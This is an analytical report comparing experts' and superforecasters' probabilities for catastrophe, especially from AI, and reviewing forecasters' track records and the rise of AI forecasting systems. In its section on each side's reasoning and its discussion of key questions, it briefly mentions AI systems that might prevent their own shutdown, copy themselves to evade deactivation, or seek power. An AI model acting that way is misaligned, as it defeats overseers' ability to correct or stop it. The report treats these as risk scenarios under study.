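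The experts also forecast catastrophe from any cause, with a median of 15% for 2100 in the rapid scenario. The institute divided each person's forecast for catastrophe caused by AI by their total to find AI's share of the risk. The median expert's share was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Those with higher shares argued that AI is becoming so widespread that most catastrophes would involve it. Others regarded war and pandemics as large risks even without AI.

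Even in the rapid scenario, the LEAP experts' 10% is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT without assuming rapid progress. The two panels include different kinds of people, so the gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks among the experts who answered that survey. The XPT's figure came from 30 AI experts. Experts also disagree a lot, which a median doesn't show. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

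The ninth survey also included a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The superforecasters' doubts in the XPT were therefore about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, not about harm from AI in general.

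### Lower thresholds and higher numbers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report some much higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 AI risk specialists in 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which panellists see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The panel considered 24 kinds of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and each panellist rated only those they knew about.

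For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming governments and companies take no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. By contrast, the XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%.

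The difference comes mainly from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion would qualify even if it killed nobody.

They also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the XPT reported medians. Panellists distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, a format that doesn't encourage answers as low as 0.01%. The researchers acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, especially when they rate only their own areas. The 24 figures can't be added together because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could fall under both of the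 top two categories.

LEAP's question about smaller disasters allows a rough comparison with the Delphi panel. LEAP's experts put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and thought that if it happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, which is within the range of the Delphi panel's answers for single risks. Both studies used the same financial threshold, but LEAP's threshold for deaths was only 50, compared with a million in the Delphi study. The Delphi panel was therefore probably more worried, unless its members were mostly thinking of harm to democracy and privacy, which LEAP did not count.

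The table lists the main forecasts, from the most severe events to the least. All are medians except the one marked as a mean and the two marked as sums. Each sum adds the superforecasters' medians for natural and engineered pathogens. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Event | By | Experts | Superforecasters | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 2100 | 6% | 1% | XPT, 2022 |
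| Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | XPT, 2022 |
| Human extinction from nuclear weapons | 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | XPT, 2022 |
| Human extinction from pathogens | 2100 | – | 0.012% (sum) | XPT, 2022 |
| 10% of humanity dies, any cause | 2100 | 20% | 9% | XPT, 2022 |
| 10% dies, any cause, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 15% | – | LEAP, 2026 |
| 10% dies because of AI | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | XPT, 2022 |
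| 10% dies because of AI, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% | – | LEAP, 2026 |
| 10% dies because of AI, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% | – | LEAP, 2026 |
| 10% dies because of nuclear weapons | 2100 | 8% | 4% | XPT, 2022 |
| 10% dies because of pathogens | 2100 | – | 1.8% (sum) | XPT, 2022 |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people | 2045 | 5% | 1% | Williams and colleagues, 2024 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | – | Saeri and colleagues, 2025 survey |
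| An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | 70% | LEAP, 2026 |

### Why so few people changed their minds

The choice of participants may explain part of the gap in the XPT. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often, at a rate of 51% compared with 19% for superforecasters. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader argued that the experts who stayed were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that AI could end humanity. If so, the expert medians are higher than those of the wider profession would be. The reader's explanation is a guess, but the dropout rates alone are a reason to be cautious about treating the expert medians as representative.

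Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, also criticized the choice of experts. He said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although participants saw only a fraction of the others taking part. In comments quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he also thought that 59 questions were too many for a serious debate about the few that mattered most. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, and said that comments often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details were forgotten.

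The timing may also have affected the forecasts. The XPT ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and McCluskey found that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. But when the institute followed up with a few participants in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

The groups made similar forecasts when they had data, as with global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but diverged on events without precedent. People who gave higher probabilities of catastrophe from AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, which suggests that the forecasts partly reflected general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

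Doubts about whether very powerful AI will arrive explain only some of the disagreement. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. Without that assumption, the same people had earlier given medians of 0.225% and 2% for extinction from AI. Assuming AGI reduced the experts' median from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

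Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, appear to favour the lower forecasts. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. However, Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may simply know each other's views.

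The two groups did about equally well on 38 of the questions that have resolved so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, also from the institute, reports that accuracy on short-run questions had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

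### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

In April and May 2023 the institute held a smaller and more intensive discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Of the 22 participants, eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. The organisers found this group largely through effective altruism circles and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

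Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that both groups did this well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the results.

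The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small shift had little to do with the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said it was because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

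The two sides still disagreed when the question did not require everyone to die. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, most of which would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, would find that AI models could copy themselves and evade deactivation. The sceptics would become more worried if that happened, and the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without it. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

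Even a good question closes little of the gap between the two sides, because each person's possible future forecasts have to average out to their present one. If both sides give METR's finding the same probability, the expected gap afterwards is the same as today's, provided the concerned person remains more worried either way. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely the finding is. The two sides were also mostly waiting for different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

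### The reasons on each side

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. In the XPT, forecasters with low estimates stressed that it would be hard to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI system would gain little by hunting them down, and people would fight back. Some of the 2023 sceptics added that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that many tasks would probably still need humans even if AI systems became very capable. They wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before relying on theories about it.

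The concerned group started from what humans have done to other species. Large mammals died out on most continents after people arrived, so the group saw the appearance of something more intelligent than humanity as a bad sign. XPT participants with high estimates argued that an AI system might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, or use up resources that humans need. They also argued that people might hand over critical systems because AI runs them more efficiently, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once.

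Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable.

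The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute disagreed about whether that was a weakness. One said that trusting such arguments only when they were about AI would suggest special pleading. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can just point to history. A third thought that a complicated argument's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records was strong evidence against it.

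That last point depends on superforecasters' skill extending to unprecedented events decades away, and there is very little evidence that it does. The objection to long arguments also applies to both sides, because an outcome tends to look less likely when people break it into more steps. A sceptic sees extinction as requiring a long series of unlikely steps. According to another reader, the concerned participants' summary of their own position began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right.

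The two sides were closer on what to do. Hadshar reports that after the XPT, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world spending nothing on any of the risks. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

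## How accurate have these forecasters been so far?

Months of discussion did not settle who is right about the risk from AI, so this section looks at how accurate the forecasters have been in the past. Superforecasters have an excellent record on political questions that resolve within about a year. Both they and the specialists have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Very few forecasts with known outcomes concern anything close to a global catastrophe, and these are hard to learn from.

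### The tournaments of 2011 to 2015

IARPA scored its competing teams on every day that a question was open, which rewarded them for getting close to the right answer early. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, 86.2% of the Good Judgment Project's best combined daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%. They beat the other teams by 40%, and they beat the simple average of forecasts from a control group of untrained people who worked alone by 60%. In the second year, the averaged forecasts of 60 superforecasters beat IARPA's target for the fourth year.

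Mellers and colleagues give average Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.189 for untrained people working alone, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' score was about half that of the untrained group. Superforecasters also worked in teams with each other, so talent doesn't explain all of that gap.

The largest gain, about 35%, came from how the project combined its forecasts. Recruitment, training and teamwork each added roughly 10%. The winning method averaged people's forecasts as odds and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, because each person knows only part of what the group knows. For example, if the average is 70%, squaring the odds raises the combined forecast to 84%.

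Squaring the odds would also turn a 1% chance of catastrophe into 0.01%. The tournaments can't show whether that would be an improvement. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, mostly about events between a month and a year away.

### Did superforecasters beat the intelligence agencies?

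Mellers and colleagues also write that intelligent lay people forecast 30% more accurately than professional intelligence analysts, even when the analysts had classified information. The underlying study did not test superforecasters separately, though other writers have often repeated this as a result about them.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, traces the figure to a comparison between the Good Judgment Project and a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. The project's winning entry was a formula that combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, giving more weight to people with better records, and then made the result more extreme.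 The researchers picked it afterwards from about twenty methods, although they said several others were within 2% of it.

Much of the 30% seems to have come from the formula used to combine the volunteers' forecasts. When the volunteers used a prediction market, as the analysts did, they did about as well as the analysts, and the plain average of their forecasts was notably worse. One reader of the review added that the analysts may have been forecasting outside their own fields, such as a Horn of Africa specialist guessing the price of the rouble.

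The Arb reviewers found surprisingly few studies that compare skilled forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, an unpublished extension of an earlier one, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers were still 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. One of the reviewers, Misha Yagudin, is a member of Samotsvety and had no obvious reason to understate forecasters' abilities.

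### Samotsvety, COVID-19 and Ukraine

Samotsvety won the CSET-Foretell competition by wide margins in 2020 and 2021, with a team of Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. It lists a team score of −0.912 for 2020, where lower is better, against −0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 it scored −3.259, against −0.889 for the second-placed team and −0.267 for a group of professional forecasters whom the site had recruited. Two wins in a row by such margins are unlikely to be luck, but the scores are relative to the other participants, so they also depend on how good those participants were.

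The group also made money from one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine, which is why it was fourth on the leaderboard of the betting site Insight Prediction in September 2022. It deserves credit for this, but a single bet is little evidence of how well a group judges the risk of war. Superforecasters in general seem to have misjudged the invasion, as one Samotsvety member recalled in October 2022.

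Samotsvety's record on COVID-19 comes from contests held after the outbreak had begun, when forecasters could use daily case counts. Juan Cambeiro, a member of the group, came first in an IARPA tournament on forecasting COVID-19. In another tournament, two other members finished fourth and seventh for the accuracy of their initial forecasts. Testing whether anyone predicted the pandemic would require probabilities recorded in 2019, and would still cover only one event.

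### The first results from the XPT

The XPT is a better test for questions about catastrophe because the same people forecast both the near future and the risks by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

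Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules worked well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that assumes no change will seem accurate in any period without catastrophes, but it would never predict one.

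Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than the no-change rule, but they were not more accurate than the trend.

The institute also found that the more accurate participants did not differ from the others in their views about the long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

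The experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If the people with the best short-run scores had mostly given low estimates, that would have been a reason to trust the low estimates more. They didn't, so neither group's general record is grounds for dismissing the other's estimate.

But luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions, and it could hide a modest link between skill and beliefs about risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

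### AI advanced faster than forecasters expected

The largest errors in the XPT were about AI. Participants forecast how well AI systems would do on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

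| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer every time, but they also thought the Olympiad result very unlikely. A single mistake about the speed of AI progress could have caused all four misses, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four unrelated errors would be.

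Forecasters continued to make the same mistake after 2022. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. The first two forecasts below are his own and were higher than most other people's. The others come from the wider group of forecasters or from superforecasters.

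| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, as estimated by METR | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
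| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies mostly expected progress to be slightly faster than it was. Someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have been fairly accurate. Todd alone selected these forecasts, and some were correct. Most forecasters, for example, expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment.

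One error Todd admits to, which is easy to make, is expecting benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points. Progress on many benchmarks is closer to multiplication than addition, at least while scores are low, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles five times reaches 64%, but a forecaster who sees the first doubling as a gain of two points, and expects four more like it, will predict 12%. In early 2025 it was also unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued.

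Forecasters were even further off about mathematical research. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

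On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day. About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). By early December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems.

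A single surprise like this wouldn't prove much, but forecasters have been wrong in the same direction for several years. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. Some experts he spoke to don't think there is a special problem.

If forecasters underestimate how fast AI will improve, they may also underestimate how dangerous it is. The LEAP experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who thought rapid progress had a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 3.6%, rising to 6.8% if they raised that chance to 60%. On these numbers, being wrong about speed can change the risk estimate by at most a factor of five. That can't explain the disagreement in 2023 between the sceptics and the concerned group, whose final forecasts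 of existential catastrophe were more than a hundred times apart.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and laboratory work

Forecasters have also overestimated progress in some technologies. In the XPT, superforecasters expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high, and the experts' was 60 times as high.

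The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change. Raising every technology forecast in response to the AI results would repeat the experts' mistake about hydrogen.

Forecasts about AI and biology have gone wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalists about accidental or deliberate human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% given certain possible advances in AI, such as matching a top team of virologists on a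 test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

AI had already reached that level when the forecasters thought it was years away. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The model beat 94% of the virologists, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. By the forecasters' own reasoning, the yearly risk was closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

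A high score on a written test might not mean that AI can help a beginner in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use several AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Over eight weeks, participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

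Before the results came out, the institute asked 77 people to predict them (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. There were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Still, expertise in laboratory work didn't guarantee a good forecast of how beginners would manage it.

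The trial had little effect on people's estimates of the danger. Of the 65 who took a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change was a reasonable response to one trial of mid-2025 models. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Given the record on AI benchmarks, those increases could be too small.

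### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Arguments about whether anyone can predict events decades ahead usually rely on a few famous successes or failures. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce results. Tetlock began one by collecting predictions in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored those predictions.

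In a small study, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change and which regions would break away. Fifteen of the participants specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in borders and secession.

The nuclear specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists were also more accurate than a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

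Specialists in borders had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, both groups underestimated the probability of border changes, but the error was statistically significant only for the five-year forecasts. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, including the one between Russia and Ukraine.

Accuracy depended more on the subject of the question than on how far ahead it looked. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where change happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would be right half the time. On the 25-year questions about nuclear weapons, specialists were right 97% of the time and generalists 89%. On the five-year questions about borders, the figure was 86%. Specialists can watch for the reactors or enrichment plants a country needs to build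 a bomb, but far less is known about what makes a border move.

These results probably make long-range forecasting look more accurate than it is. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and anyone who read the news could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil. The specialists did keep their lead when the researchers scored only the hard cases. The answer scale also went up in steps of ten percentage points, and forecasters were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one.

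### Judging forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25. The other participants gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat in either period, so the specialists got better scores.

The specialists' answers were also more consistent. A 5% risk every ten years adds up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over a century, which matches their average forecast. The others' 13% for ten years would add up to 75%, but they said 42%. Either they expected the world to become much safer, or they didn't work out how quickly a steady risk accumulates. The two groups' forecasts for 2097 were almost the same, so knowing which group had been more accurate doesn't help anyone decide what to believe about the rest of the century.

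Their scores for the first 25 years depended on a single outcome, and Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk in that period was 5% or a billion times smaller. They calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73, despite the specialists' better record on which countries would build a bomb. Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of war, and would have looked wise if one had happened.

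A good record supports some parts of a catastrophe forecast more than others. The tournaments included many questions about whether fighting would break out or a leader would lose power within a year, so superforecasters' judgments on the first steps towards a nuclear war deserve some weight. They have no comparable record on the later steps, such as whether a war between two countries would spread or how many people would die in a nuclear winter. For AI, even forecasts of the early steps are in doubt, because forecasters have been wrong about what the technology would be able to do within a year or two.

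## How well do AI systems forecast without human help?

During 2026, the best AI forecasters became about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Researchers have also started asking AI models how likely a global catastrophe is. There is much less reason to trust those answers, because the models' accuracy has been tested on questions about things like share prices and elections.

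### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster takes a language model through a series of research steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one of the most accurate of these systems, which Cassi AI developed. Suppose the question is whether a country's government will fall before March. A model first breaks this into smaller questions, such as whether a confidence vote is coming up and how many members have left the ruling coalition, and writes search queries. The program then retrieves recent documents and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models make forecasts from the remaining documents, and another language model then examines their reasoning and chooses one probability.

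In the last step, the final model can disregard a forecast based on outdated information, which a plain average would include. For example, one model might give 40% based on a report of a confidence vote that parliament has since cancelled.

In July 2026 Scott Alexander tried a similar system from the company FutureSearch and described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked it whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance, cited 212 sources and charged $8. Its main argument was that too many things had to go right, from finding a defence against more than 200 viruses to persuading people to use it for a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster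 gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that any of them is right.

Simple systems used to forecast as well as more complex ones. Metaculus enters its own bots in its tournaments and gives them all the same short prompt. Each model reads the question and a summary of the news, then writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. One of these bots won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, but none made the top ten in spring 2026. According to its maker, that season's winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research services in parallel, had a model read screenshots of the web pages that would decide a question, and combined the results of several runs.

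The great advantage of these systems is speed. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) concluded that AI had come close to the best human forecasters, though he had written a year earlier that it couldn't compete with them. He also noted that the systems still can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply the rules of probability, and can be too confident in their own reasoning.

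### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates using regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Dataset questions suit AI because answering them well mostly means looking up numbers and working out base rates. Market questions more often require a judgment about a one-off event.

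AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median across the whole benchmark. The best was Cassi's. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no identified system had done before. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

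Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts on July 21, 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute compares the two groups by adjusting everyone's scores for the difficulty of their questions. For a market question, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, and subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error. If the market price is 80% for an event that happens, the market's squared error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a squared error of 0.01, and so an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market.

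*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) interprets the benchmark's scores using its public data. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.022. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters and −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi, so either could rank above the other.

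Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well AI models did on them. The overall score weights dataset and market questions equally, although the superforecasters have 521 resolved dataset questions and only 57 resolved market questions.

The adjustment would be unfair if the superforecasters got questions on which the market was easy to beat. Dominus checked this and found that correcting for it would change their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. A harder problem is that prediction markets have grown enormously since 2024, and AI systems now trade on them. If this has changed how hard the markets are to beat, the comparison is biased against the newer AI systems if the markets have improved, or in their favor if the markets have become worse.

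New human forecasts would settle most of this. The institute planned another superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December. On November 19, Alexander was still citing the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, responded to the July announcement within days in *Not So Fast*. The company complained that the AI systems had matched "a frozen July 2024 snapshot" of people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in.

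This criticism is fair, but the benchmark probably doesn't hide a huge human lead. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, so it already includes the benefit of combining forecasts. In the tournaments of 2011 to 2015, combining forecasts improved accuracy by about 35%, while teamwork improved it by roughly 10%. The value of regular updating is harder to judge, because ForecastBench scores only one forecast from each side on each market question. An AI system can also update its forecasts, at much lower cost than a team of people.

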